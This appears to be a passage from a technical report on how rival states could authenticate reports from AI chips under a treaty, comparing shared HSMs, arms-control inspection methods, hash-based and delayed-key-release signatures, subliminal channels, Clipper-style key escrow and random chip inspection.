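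IANA's new HSMs have several features that rival governments would want. They have separate credentials for using the key, administering the device, reading its log and making backups. Backups go only to a dedicated backup HSM. A built-in display lets witnesses see what the device is doing, which ICANN gave as one of its reasons for choosing the device.

### Officers who can be bypassed

The root key's custodians come from many countries but do not represent those countries. IANA invites statements of interest from the technical community and selects the custodians as individuals. It also runs both sites, and its policy requires everything needed to activate the HSMs to be kept there, so the officers bring only the keys to their deposit boxes.

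If the officers don't come, IANA can proceed without them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff who cannot postpone a ceremony drill open the boxes on camera and use the cards. If neither site is accessible, they may generate a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere. This makes sense for the internet, which can't wait for a missing officer, but it means the officers are there mainly to witness any misuse.

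Rival states would need the device to be unusable without a quorum of their cards. They would have to take the cards home or put them under their own guard, and no operator could have an emergency procedure for replacing them. The states would also use the device much more often. Crypto officers attend ceremonies once or twice a year, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, whereas a million chips might report every day.

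### Who built the device?

An HSM hides the key from its users, but its maker may still be able to extract it. Suppose the maker's government has hidden a few instructions in the HSM. When a submitted tag contains a certain pattern and the number 17, the HSM returns "valid" if the 17th bit of the master key K is 1 and "invalid" if it is 0. After 256 such queries, one for each bit, that government has the key. Tags are supposed to look random, so a log of all the queries would show the other states only that some reports passed and others failed. Simmons found that signatures can carry hidden messages, so an HSM that signs its answers could leak the key even faster.

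Arms-control engineers have faced the same difficulty with instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads. The host state declares that a container holds a warhead, and the monitoring state wants to measure it. The measurement would reveal design secrets, so the instrument sits behind an "information barrier" that releases only agreed facts, such as whether the amount of plutonium is above a threshold. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) distinguish authentication, which gives the monitor confidence that the reading is true, from certification, which gives the host confidence that no secrets leak. Each is fairly easy alone, but a barrier that hides the warhead's secrets also hides evidence that the instrument works. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because whoever examines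 it last could tamper with it.

With a shared HSM, every state would have both worries, because each wants true answers and none wants the key to leak to a rival. The procedure proposed by MacArthur and colleagues has six steps:

1. The two sides design the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
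3. The monitor picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. Any others stay under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The protection that random selection gives depends on the number of copies. Suppose there are 20, one goes into use, and inspectors dismantle five others and always recognise a rigged one. A cheat does best by rigging three copies. There is then a 15% chance that a rigged copy goes into use, but only about an 8% chance that this happens and the inspectors find nothing. The chance that they catch the cheat is 60%. Dismantling more copies helps only up to a point, because a cheat who rigs a single copy has a 5% chance that it goes into use, and inspectors would then find nothing wrong with any of the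 others. To bring the risk below 1%, the states would need more than 100 copies.

These figures hold only if the draw is honest and no component is swapped afterwards. *Defining the Questions*, a Los Alamos research agenda by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, describes two ways the host might cheat. It might swap a component during a fire alarm or a medical emergency, since people often miss changes they aren't watching for. It might also steer the choice, as stage magicians do, by making one copy easier to reach and putting the inspectors under time pressure. Hauck and colleagues suggest sealing each component in a tamper-indicating container as soon as the inspectors choose it. The states could prevent steering by drawing serial numbers with the same procedure they use for joint challenges.

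An HSM is easier to test than a warhead detector. Anyone can load a practice key and submit thousands of valid and invalid tags, while a full test of the detector requires kilograms of plutonium or uranium inside the host's facility. But tests cannot rule out hidden code that activates only on a secret input, and nobody may take the HSM home to dismantle it once it has held the real key. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. They describe joint development as only partly demonstrated and say that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

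### The Red Box and shared inspection equipment

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, describes a device called the Red Box that would do part of what a shared HSM does. The Red Box combines secret and public keys to authenticate data from a set of sensors around a warhead. It verifies that the data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything too sensitive and forwards the rest to the monitor, who can still trust it.

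A similar box for AI chips could check the MAC tag on a chip's report and sign the report if the tag is valid. Any number of states could verify the signature. If the box signed the parts of a report separately, a host could withhold a chip's exact position and still prove which country the chip is in. But whoever controlled the box could sign false reports about every chip, so it would need the same joint control as an HSM that only returns verdicts.

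The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already shares some cameras and seals with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and with ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil run together. If two inspectorates held the same secret key for a camera, either could forge its pictures. That risk is smaller for them than for rival governments, because both are trying to catch cheating by the plant's operator and have little reason to deceive each other. Their sharing shows that two organisations can rely on one device, but not that rival governments would. In most IAEA inspections, according to MacArthur and colleagues, the agency designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host can then certify it. Rivals would be less willing to let one party build everything.

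### A device made of parts that distrust each other

The states could each supply a part of the device instead of looking for one that everyone trusts. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, an HSM the team built from 120 smartcard chips. The chips form 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. The three chips generate a private key together, and each keeps only its own share. Each chip commits to the public part of its share with a hash before revealing it, so a rigged chip cannot choose its share based on the others. To sign, each chip computes a partial signature, and the host computer adds the three together. The key stays secret as long as at least one of the three chips is not compromised.

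Mavroudis and colleagues estimate security by assuming that chips fail independently. If each of three chips has a 10% chance of being rigged, the chance that all three are rigged is one in 1,000. They also make a point that matters more for rival states: the device can tolerate every chip being rigged, provided that no single adversary controls them all. Beijing and Washington might each rig the chip they supply, but neither could obtain the key without the other's help.

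With all 40 groups running, Myst performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second, and that signing rate is more than enough for the verdicts on a million daily reports. Using several chips for an operation instead of one added less than 1% to the time. Each group needs all three of its chips, so a single chip that doesn't do its part can stop the group. Groups of five with a threshold of three would keep working if two chips failed.

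Myst requires trust in whoever writes and installs the chips' software, though rival states could each program their own chips. Its more serious limitation for this purpose is that it performs only elliptic-curve operations, whose partial results can simply be added together, unlike those of HMAC and CMAC. The chips could use subkeys to produce partial tags, but the part of the device that combined them would then have access to valid tags and could leak them. To keep the tags hidden, the chips would have to run a multiparty computation inside the device.

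The short distances would make the computation much faster. HMAC with SHA-256 takes about 3,200 rounds, or more than five minutes between distant capitals. If chips on one circuit board could finish a round in a millisecond, HMAC would take about three seconds, and CMAC with AES-256 would take less than a tenth of a second. But the states would lose much of the simplicity that made an HSM attractive, and all the shares of the key would be in one building.

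### If the host country seizes the device

Any government can send soldiers into a building on its own territory, and if it seizes the only HSM, checking stops everywhere. A second HSM in another country would let the checks continue. IANA similarly keeps a complete set of equipment at each of two sites, but both are in the United States, so this arrangement protects the root key from an earthquake but not from seizure by the US government.

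Losing the key would be worse than losing the device, because a government that extracts K can forge reports for every chip. IANA's policy treats a new key as compromised if the chain of custody breaks while a backup is in transit, even with no sign of theft. By the same rule, the other states would have to stop trusting any report that arrived after the seizure. They could still trust earlier reports if they had kept their own signed copies of the log. If the chips could not accept new keys, the states might never again be able to use MACs to check them.

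The states can make the device less worth seizing. One of MacArthur and colleagues' design principles is that no component should store sensitive information once the power is off. An HSM could follow this principle by storing K only in encrypted form, with the decryption key split among the custodians' cards. A government that took the device while it was off would also need a quorum of cards to recover K. While the HSM is running, K has to be in its memory, so the tamper sensors must erase it before an intruder can reach it.

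Instead of leaving the hardware security module (HSM) running all day, custodians could meet once a week to start it, check the stored reports and shut it down. If it could check 1,000 reports per second, a million would take about 17 minutes. But the custodians would have to travel or station people nearby, and an urgent report would have to wait until a quorum could gather.

If every state had its own copy, no single government could stop the checks, but each would have the master key in a device it could attack in private for years. A copy would be safer if the key were encrypted and the cards were kept abroad, but its owner would then need the other states' help to start it.

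## The case for hash-based signatures and delayed key release instead

Separate keys, subkeys, joint computation and shared hardware all limit what a state can do with a secret that lets it check reports. It is simpler to give the checkers no secret. Ordinary signatures do this, but treaty parties may not want to rely for decades on the mathematical problems behind them. Hash-based signatures and delayed key release also let anyone check a report, and they need only a hash function, which HMAC already depends on. A hash function is a public function that scrambles any input into a short string and that nobody can run backwards. With a hash-based signature, the chip reveals secrets whose hashes it published earlier. With delayed key release, the chip tags the report with an ordinary MAC and publishes the key once it is too late to forge a report with it.

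### Lamport's one-time signature

According to Anderson and colleagues, Leslie Lamport's scheme from the 1970s was the first published way to produce such evidence without asymmetric encryption. Suppose a report's hash is four bits, 1011. Beforehand, the chip draws eight random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1 at each position, and publishes their hashes as its public key. To sign, it reveals the number for 1 at the first position, the number for 0 at the second, and the numbers for 1 at the third and fourth. Anyone can hash these four numbers and compare the results with the public key. To forge a signature for a report whose hash is 1010, someone would need the number for 0 at the last position, but the chip has published only that number's hash.

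With a 256-bit hash, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and each signature 8 kilobytes. The chip can also safely use each key only once. After signing four reports with the same key, it has revealed both numbers at all but about 32 of the 256 positions. A forger could then reword a false report until its hash calls for only the revealed numbers at those 32, which takes about four billion attempts, or a few minutes on a good computer.

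### What the standard schemes add

Ralph Merkle found a way for one short public key to verify signatures made with many one-time keys. The chip hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains to serve as the short public key. Each signature includes the hashes a checker needs to compute the root from the one-time public key for that signature, which is 15 hashes for 32,768 keys.

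LMS and XMSS, two schemes that NIST approved in 2020, combine such a tree with a more compact one-time signature. In LMS, the chip can sign a whole byte with one value. To sign the byte 200, it hashes a secret 200 times and publishes the result. The checker hashes that result 55 more times and should reach the published end of the chain. A forger could turn a signature for 200 into one for 201 by hashing once more, but could not produce one for 199 without reversing a hash. The chip therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises, so every forgery requires reversing a hash in either the message or the checksum.

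In both schemes the chip must record which keys it has used. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, removes this requirement. It uses a tree so large that the chip can pick a key at the bottom pseudorandomly for each report, and these keys remain secure even if one is occasionally reused.

The table gives approximate signing times for a small security processor that computes 30,000 hashes per second in software and for one that computes a million per second with a hash circuit. The LMS and XMSS figures assume the chip has stored its tree, which doesn't need to be secret.

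| Scheme | Signature | Signatures per key | Hashes to sign | Time in software | Time with a hash circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, 192-bit hash | 1,020 bytes | 32,768 | 3,300 | 0.1 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| XMSS, 256-bit hash | 2,820 bytes | about 1 million | 1,500 | 0.05 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| SLH-DSA, smallest | 7,856 bytes | 2^64 | 2.2 million | 73 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| SLH-DSA, fast version | 17,088 bytes | 2^64 | 110,000 | 4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

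LMS looks like the best fit. Its signature is less than half as long as the smallest ML-DSA signature, and a tree with 32,768 signatures allows a report every 80 minutes for five years. Creating the tree takes about 217 million hashes, or two hours in software, but the chip does this only once.

The difficulty is the counter, because if the host resets it, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moment, the chip may sign two reports with one key, and the host can use the two signatures to forge a third. The NSA is cautious here. According to slides by Stern (2026), it approves LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, which a vendor does rarely and on its own premises, and gives ML-DSA as the general-purpose signature. A chip in a rival's data centre would need a counter that physically cannot go back, such as a row of fuses. SLH-DSA has no counter, but a voltage glitch during signing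 can make it reuse one of its internal one-time keys. The signature usually still passes the normal check, so the chip would have to compute each signature twice and compare the two, which doubles the signing time.

### The Guy Fawkes protocol

Anderson and colleagues started from a puzzle about Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. How could a modern Fawkes prove to a newspaper that a series of messages all came from him, without being caught? A secret codeword works only once, because anyone who hears it can use it. Their solution is to commit to each message before revealing the codeword that authenticates it. For a chip, it would run like this:

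1. The states already hold h(X1), the hash of a secret codeword X1.
2. The chip writes a report m and draws its next codeword, X2. It sends out only Z = h(m, h(X2), X1).
3. The states record Z in a log.
4. The chip reveals m, h(X2) and X1.
5. Anyone can check that X1 has the hash from step 1 and that the three values together hash to Z.

Everyone now knows X1, but a forger would have needed it before step 4 to log a false report first. h(X2) is the starting point for the next report. Signing takes two hash computations, compared with hundreds for the hash-based signatures of the 1990s. The SALT II design also released its keys only after the parties had logged the message.

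The host sits between the chip and the log, so it could try to convince the chip that Z was in the log when it was not. If it succeeded, the chip would reveal X1. The host could then log a false report with a codeword of its own and impersonate the chip from then on. The chip therefore needs a receipt that the host cannot fake. The states could sign receipts with LMS on their own servers, and a chip that checks LMS signatures on its firmware could check these too. The first codeword must also be authenticated some other way. Anderson and colleagues suggest a conventional signature or delivery by a separate route.

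### TESLA and Galileo

TESLA, which Adrian Perrig and colleagues published in 2000, uses a clock instead of the receipt. The chip picks its last key at random, hashes it repeatedly to get all the earlier ones, and then uses the keys in reverse order. In a toy version, the "hash" of a number is its square plus one, keeping the remainder after division by 101. (Real hash functions are much harder to reverse.) Starting from 7, the chain is 7, 50, 77, 72. The chip publishes 72 at the start. It tags Monday's report with a MAC under the key 77 and publishes 77 on Tuesday. Anyone can then confirm that 77² + 1 leaves a remainder of 72 and check Monday's tag. Tuesday's key is 50, which nobody else can work out from 77. If Monday's key gets lost on the way, the states can calculate it from Tuesday's.

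The states must reject Monday's report unless it arrives before the chip could have released Monday's key. With a 16-byte tag and a 32-byte key, each report carries 48 bytes of authentication, whether five or 193 states check it. Separate tags for five states would take 80 bytes.

Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have used TESLA since July 2025 in an operational service that lets receivers detect false navigation messages. The satellites can spare only 20 bits per second for authentication, so they send 40-bit tags and release the 128-bit keys about 30 seconds later. A receiver needs an independent source of approximate time, or an attacker could replay old messages with keys that are already public. The operator signs the start of the key chain with an elliptic-curve signature, and a Merkle tree authenticates replacement public keys.

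Galileo shows that delayed key release works for a very large audience on a very slow link. But unlike a satellite, a verification chip would sit on a rival's territory, where its host could tamper with its clock. By speeding up the clock, the host could make the chip release Monday's key on Sunday, then forge Monday's report in time for the deadline. To prevent this, the chip would have to get signed time from the verifying states, or wait for their receipts as in the Guy Fawkes protocol.

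Once a key is public, a report and its tag prove nothing without evidence of when they arrived. Anderson and colleagues point out that when all the codewords in a two-way exchange are public, anyone can insert false content into a record of the exchange. They suggest that each party keep its last codeword for a judge, or have a notary sign the codeword's hash together with the transcript. Rival states could each keep a copy of the log and sign one another's copies every day. An arbitrator could then rely on the log unless all the states conspired, but would not need a log at all with a hash-based signature.

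### Would they survive if other signatures fell?

Elliptic curves look weakest. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week. In 2019, he had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) tells US agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use.

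The danger grew more immediate in December 2026, when the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their transition at once. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The NSA had listed algorithms to check, and according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news summary, one cryptographer guessed from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves were vulnerable. Nobody has confirmed this, and the list does not include P-384, the curve that Nvidia's network devices use.

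HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme with 555-byte signatures, reached the third round of NIST's contest for additional signature standards in May 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours of work with one researcher. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice to reduce the work of recovering a key at the smallest size from an expected 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling their size, which would have made HAWK much less appealing. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

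HAWK's security proof was correct. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof showed forging a signature to be at least as hard as solving a certain lattice puzzle, but the puzzle turned out to be easier than the designers had estimated. Two years of expert review had not found the attack, though Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that in hindsight only one modest step had been missing.

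The attack does not carry over to ML-DSA, and other reported attacks on lattices have so far been wrong or impractical. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes two claims that failed. In June, a team proposed a much faster attack on HAWK, but within days Saarinen's AI-assisted implementation showed that one of the attack's assumptions was wrong. In August, Daniel Simon published a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, and three other researchers proved that it does not work. It is still unknown whether any such algorithm exists. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, also found by a Claude model. Against NIST's standards, it needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, and Cloudflare estimated that it would require billions of error-corrected qubits or more. The cryptographers who reviewed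 it expect improvements.

The same AI research has made less progress against symmetric functions. Anthropic's model made an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster, but the full cipher has ten rounds. Even the faster attack requires encryptions of about 2^105 chosen inputs. The improvement against the old hash function SHA-1 was less than tenfold.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect hash-based signatures to be broken last. Anderson and colleagues cite a proof by John Rompel that secure signatures are possible as long as one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Without them, no signature scheme could be secure, and neither could a MAC that protects an unlimited number of reports with one short key. A particular function such as SHA-256 could still fail, but that would also put HMAC with SHA-256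 at risk. A state that distrusts LMS for this reason has little reason to trust HMAC, though it could use CMAC, which depends on AES, or the long polynomial keys.

### When a MAC is still the better tool

A chip with no signing circuit can still produce hash-based signatures if it can run new firmware and compute HMAC, though LMS also requires a safe counter. For chips that now sign with elliptic curves, the states could have each chip create a hash-based key and certify it with its old signature. They would have to do this while the old signatures are still secure, because a host that could forge them could certify a key of its own. Only chips whose circuits can produce only a MAC, with a key that never leaves the chip, need a split key.

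Signature size is a weaker objection than it seems. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, calls large signatures the main problem with the current set of post-quantum signature schemes. That matters for web servers, which send signatures with every new connection. A million chips that report once a day would produce about 1 gigabyte of LMS signatures each day, or 7.9 gigabytes of the smallest SLH-DSA signatures, compared with 80 megabytes if each report carried five MAC tags instead. A single data centre could send any of these amounts in minutes.

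Speed is the bigger concern in a timed location check, because every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the distance at which the chip might be. A chip that takes two seconds to sign therefore cannot sign its answer in time. Instead, it can sign the hash of a fresh secret beforehand, use that secret as a MAC key to answer the landmark immediately, and reveal the secret after the states have logged the answer. The chip then answers as fast as a MAC allows, and anyone can check the answer afterward, without any state holding a key in advance.

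### The host's fear of hidden messages

A host might accept all of this and still refuse to let signatures leave the country, because it cannot tell what else they contain. Simmons gave an example in which a message carries one hidden bit. The host has a decryption key for reading every message and believes the monitoring device has only one matching encryption key. The device actually has two, e1 and e2, and the host's key decrypts the output of either to the same message. The device uses e1 to send a 0 and e2 to send a 1. The host reads "no tremor today" in both cases. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the same words with each and sees which result matches the one the device sent. Ten such messages would be enough to reveal which of 1,000 silos held a missile.

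ElGamal signatures have room for much more hidden data. In a version with tiny numbers, the chip's signing key is 6, the report is 5, and the chip hides the number 3 by using it where it should use a random number. The chip computes x = 2^3 = 8, then finds the y for which 6x + 3y leaves remainder 5 when divided by 10. That is 9, since 48 + 27 = 75. The signature (8, 9) passes the normal check. A receiver who knows the signing key solves 6 × 8 + 9r = 5, again using remainders after division by 10, and gets r = 3. This receiver could also forge the chip's signatures, so it would most likely be a chip maker's government that had kept copies of the keys. A receiver without the key can still get a few bits if the chip keeps signing until the signature happens to end in those bits.

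Modern elliptic-curve signatures and ML-DSA also let a chip hide messages in its signatures, because an outsider cannot check how the chip chose its random values. SLH-DSA signatures begin with a value of 16 to 32 bytes that the chip can choose freely. LMS signatures contain such a value too, but the treaty could require the chip to derive it from the states' joint challenge, and the host could check that it did. The rest of an LMS signature follows from keys that the chip fixed when it made its hash tree. A dishonest manufacturer could hide a message in those keys, but the chip could not use them to leak information it obtained later.

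MACs are not clearly better. HMAC and CMAC allow only one correct tag for each message, but the host cannot check it without the key. If each state has its own key, only state A can interpret the 16-byte tag meant for it, and a chip working for A could fill those bytes with anything. A tag that the states check jointly is safer, because the other states would see a false one fail. TESLA may suit the host best, because its keys are fixed from the start and the host can check every tag once the key is released. The Guy Fawkes protocol lacks this advantage because the chip chooses a new codeword for every report. Simmons objected that delayed release makes the host trust the other side in the meantime, but he was considering fully encrypted messages. With TESLA, the host can read the report immediately and has to wait only to check a 16-byte tag.

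The host can also take part in making the signature. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed this for treaty monitoring, with the host as an "active warden". The signer commits to a random number, the warden supplies another, and the signature has to use their product, so neither side controls it. Desmedt's schemes depend on factoring being hard, and a quantum computer could factor easily. They also don't stop a chip from leaking secrets through the timing of its transmissions, which is possible with any kind of authentication.

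### What test-ban monitoring uses today

The CTBTO, which monitors the nuclear test ban, chose signatures. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, describes how the organisation adopted the US signature standard for its stations in 1999, using DSA, a descendant of ElGamal's scheme. When its keys and its hash function, SHA-1, became too weak, the organisation began moving to elliptic-curve signatures, and by 2018 it had tested them at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. Managing the certificates has been harder than signing, and Miljanovic and colleagues call the existing method a frequent source of deployment problems. In April 2026 the organisation was still training station operators to generate key pairs and install certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

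*Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a conference poster by Mukhortova and Afonin from a Moscow university, gives some support to using MACs in on-site inspections, where inspectors send readings from tablets to a server. The two researchers compared HMAC with elliptic-curve signatures and found HMAC faster. They recommend HMAC for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. The comparison is their own, not the organisation's policy, and it assumes that the inspectors and whoever runs the server can trust each other with a shared key.

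The stations will have to change their signatures again before quantum computers can break elliptic curves. The last change required new software and, in some cases, a €56 smartcard to replace a device that cost over €1,000. Technicians can visit the stations, since there are only a few hundred. A million chips in rivals' data centres would be much harder to refit, so the chips' designers would have to include a hash-based method from the start.

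## Whether rivals can trust how the key enters the chip and stays there

A chip needs its whole MAC key to make tags, even if rival states divide the key among themselves. If the chip's maker, the host state or the factory that loads the key has a copy, that party can forge reports without the custodians' help, even if the custodians use subkeys, multiparty computation or a shared HSM.

Signing keys are easier to protect at this stage than MAC keys. A chip can generate its own private key and send out only the public key, so nobody outside the chip handles a secret. A MAC key has to exist both inside the chip and among the checkers, so someone has to carry it between them. In the 1990s, the US government set up a programme to load secret keys into chips while two custodians watched.

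### The Clipper chip

Clipper encrypted telephone calls, and the government wanted to be able to decrypt them with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. Two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, kept the means to reconstruct it. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the system worked in 1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so this is an insiders' account. A loading session went like this:

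1. Each agency used its own computer to generate a random seed and a number that would later help encrypt the stored keys.
2. Officers from both agencies carried these on floppy disks, in numbered tamper-evident packages, to a high-security room. At least one officer from each agency had to stay there throughout. If one stepped out, everybody left, and it took officers from both agencies to reopen the door.
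3. The officers loaded the seeds into a workstation and typed in some arbitrary characters. From these, the workstation generated a key and a random string for each chip. It XORed the two to get a second string, so the XOR of the two strings was the key.
4. A programming device wrote the keys into the chips, at about 120 chips an hour.
5. The workstation encrypted the strings under a key made from both agencies' numbers. One agency's officers took home the first string for each chip, and the other's took home the second. Both agencies kept their disks in safes that took two people to open.
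6. Before leaving, the officers ran a program that erased the key data from the workstation, and they locked up its hard disks.

Neither agency could recover a key alone, because each had only one of the two strings for each chip and could not decrypt even that one without the other agency's number. For a wiretap, officers from both agencies would take their disks to a special decryption computer, which would rebuild the chip's key. Investigators had to erase the key by the time the authorisation expired. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any real keys in this way.

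NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) estimates that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. It also reports that nearly all public comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. Some objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent.

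Clipper also showed that check values must be too long to guess. Matt Blaze of AT&T found that software could get past its 16-bit check in about 42 minutes by trying one value after another.

Rivals could not copy the loading procedure that Denning and Smid describe unchanged, because the workstation generated every key whole before splitting it. A rigged workstation could have kept copies of the keys, or ignored the seeds and produced keys that its programmer could predict. The officers would not have noticed, because they never saw the keys. Both agencies also served one government, which could have ordered them to pool their disks. Micali and Sidney described a safer way to create keys, in which each trustee generated its own string and only the chip combined them.

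### Loading the keys one state at a time

Rival states can do without the workstation if each loads its own subkeys straight into the chip. Suppose three states use the 2-of-3 rule, with subkeys s_AB, s_AC and s_BC, each known to two states:

1. Each pair of states derives its subkeys for a batch of chips from a master subkey that never leaves home.
2. State A connects a loading device that it built itself and writes s_AB into the chip. The other states watch to make sure that A does not open or swap the chip, but A shields the cable so that they cannot read the subkey.
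3. The chip locks s_AB, so that nobody can read or overwrite it.
4. A and B each send the chip a random number, and it returns a MAC under s_AB. Both check the answers, which tells B that A loaded the subkey they had agreed on.
5. B loads s_BC and C loads s_AC in the same way.
6. The chip permanently disables the function that answers under a single subkey. From then on it gives out only the XOR of all three outputs. The states jointly check a test report to confirm that the chip uses every subkey.

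Without the last step, A could ask the chip for outputs under s_BC, the one subkey A lacks, and use them to forge that chip's reports.

Only the chip ever holds all three subkeys. A's loading device can leak s_AB, which A knows anyway, but it might also exploit a flaw in the chip to read subkeys that are already there. The last state to load could read the most subkeys this way, so the states could draw lots for the loading order before each batch. The designers could also make the loading port accept only one short message in a fixed format.

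The same steps work for multiparty computation, because it also divides the key into three pieces, each known to two states. The chip XORs the pieces into one key instead of XORing the outputs. Separate keys for every state are simpler, since each state loads its own and shares it with nobody. A shared HSM is more awkward because it is designed to keep keys inside but has to pass one to every chip. The custodians could connect it directly to the chips during a joint session and disable its key-release function afterwards.

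At Clipper's rate of 120 chips an hour, one station would take almost a year of continuous work to load a million chips. Three loading steps would not necessarily take three times as long, because the states could work on different chips at the same time, as on an assembly line.

### Secrets added after manufacture

Some designs already let a buyer add a secret after the chip leaves the factory. Caliptra, the open design for a chip's security block, starts with a secret that the manufacturer burns into fuses. When the chip arrives, the buyer can burn in up to 32 more bytes, called field entropy, and at the next start the chip derives a new identity from both secrets. A thief who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot derive this identity without the field entropy (CHIPS Alliance, 2024).

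This protection depends on the buyer enrolling the real chip. A thief with the factory secret could pose as the chip and enrol a false identity, so the buyer needs other evidence that the chip is real. Having the chip on a bench in front of an inspector would be enough. Field entropy also fails if someone reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair. CHIPS Alliance's threat model excludes physical attacks that open the chip's package, but a host state with a good laboratory would probably try them.

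In Caliptra, the chip's owner adds the secret. Here the owner would be a data centre in the host state, which must not know the key, so the verifying states would have to write to the fuses instead. The fuses have room for only one 256-bit subkey, and even the 2-of-3 rule needs three. Caliptra uses the secret to derive signing keys, so the designers would also have to add a way to derive MAC keys from it.

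The *Device Provisioning* document for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, assumes that neither the foundry that makes the chips nor the company that packages and tests them can be relied on to keep a secret. So a server with an HSM on the factory floor encrypts each chip's secrets with a temporary public key that the chip has just generated. The new owner can later add its own secrets in the same way from a remote server. Verifying states could use this method to load their subkeys from home.

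OpenTitan's encryption relies on elliptic curves, so anyone who recorded the loading session and later gained access to a large quantum computer could recover the MAC key. Lattice-based encryption would help only states that trust lattices. Loading the key over a cable in a guarded room would require no encryption. OpenTitan's security model also assumes that the foundry and the packaging company won't conspire to defeat the check that a chip is genuine, but a government with power over both companies could force them to.

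A chip could instead generate its own MAC key and give each state a share. The states wouldn't have to load anything, but they would have to trust the chip's random number generator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that the NSA may have deliberately weakened, as an example of suspected sabotage. If a chip's generator had a similar weakness, the generator's designer could predict the key and all the shares. When the states supply the subkeys, the key doesn't depend on the chip's generator.

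### What random inspection can catch

Loading the keys carefully does not help if the chip's maker has added a circuit that leaks them. The usual remedy is to choose finished chips at random and take them apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000 extensively and taking detailed images of at least some of those. If a factory added 1,000 rigged chips to its production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one.

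For a production run of a million chips, the table gives the approximate number that inspectors would have to take apart to find at least one rigged chip, assuming they always recognise one:

| Rigged chips | Share of the run | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,500 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 259,000 | 369,000 |

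If the inspectors recognise only one rigged chip in ten, they need to sample ten times as many chips, which is impossible for the last row of the table. At $30,000 per chip, a sample of 3,000 costs $90 million, or 0.3% of the price of the whole run. These odds are much better than with a shared HSM, where the states might have only 20 copies to choose from.

Whether these odds are good enough depends on the cheat's goal. A host that plans to hide a large training run needs thousands of rigged chips, which a sample of a few thousand would probably expose. A state that wants to frame a rival may need only one rigged chip and one false report, and no affordable sample is likely to find one rigged chip among a million. Aarne and Petrie would assign chips to customers as randomly as possible, so that nobody could steer a rigged batch to a chosen buyer. That would also make it harder to frame a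 particular country.

Copying a key leaves no trace in the chip. If a state's own loading device sends the subkeys to a spy, inspectors could dismantle all million chips and find nothing wrong. Each state therefore has to guard its loading device as closely as its master subkeys.

Taking a chip apart is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors would strip off the chip's layers, which may number up to 100, and scan each with an electron microscope. They could save time by scanning only the security circuits, or by using several copies of the chip and scanning a different layer of each. They would then compare the images with the layout the designer had declared, and the layout with the logical design. These comparisons would not reveal a back door in the design itself, because it would be in every chip and the images would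 still match the layout. The states would have to examine the design before production to find it.

### The sceptics' case

China and the United States already distrust each other over chips. China has made allegations about the H20, and the United States fears that chips will end up where they are not allowed. Aarne and Petrie describe widespread smuggling after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. States this suspicious of each other would examine every step in putting a key into a chip and keeping it there.

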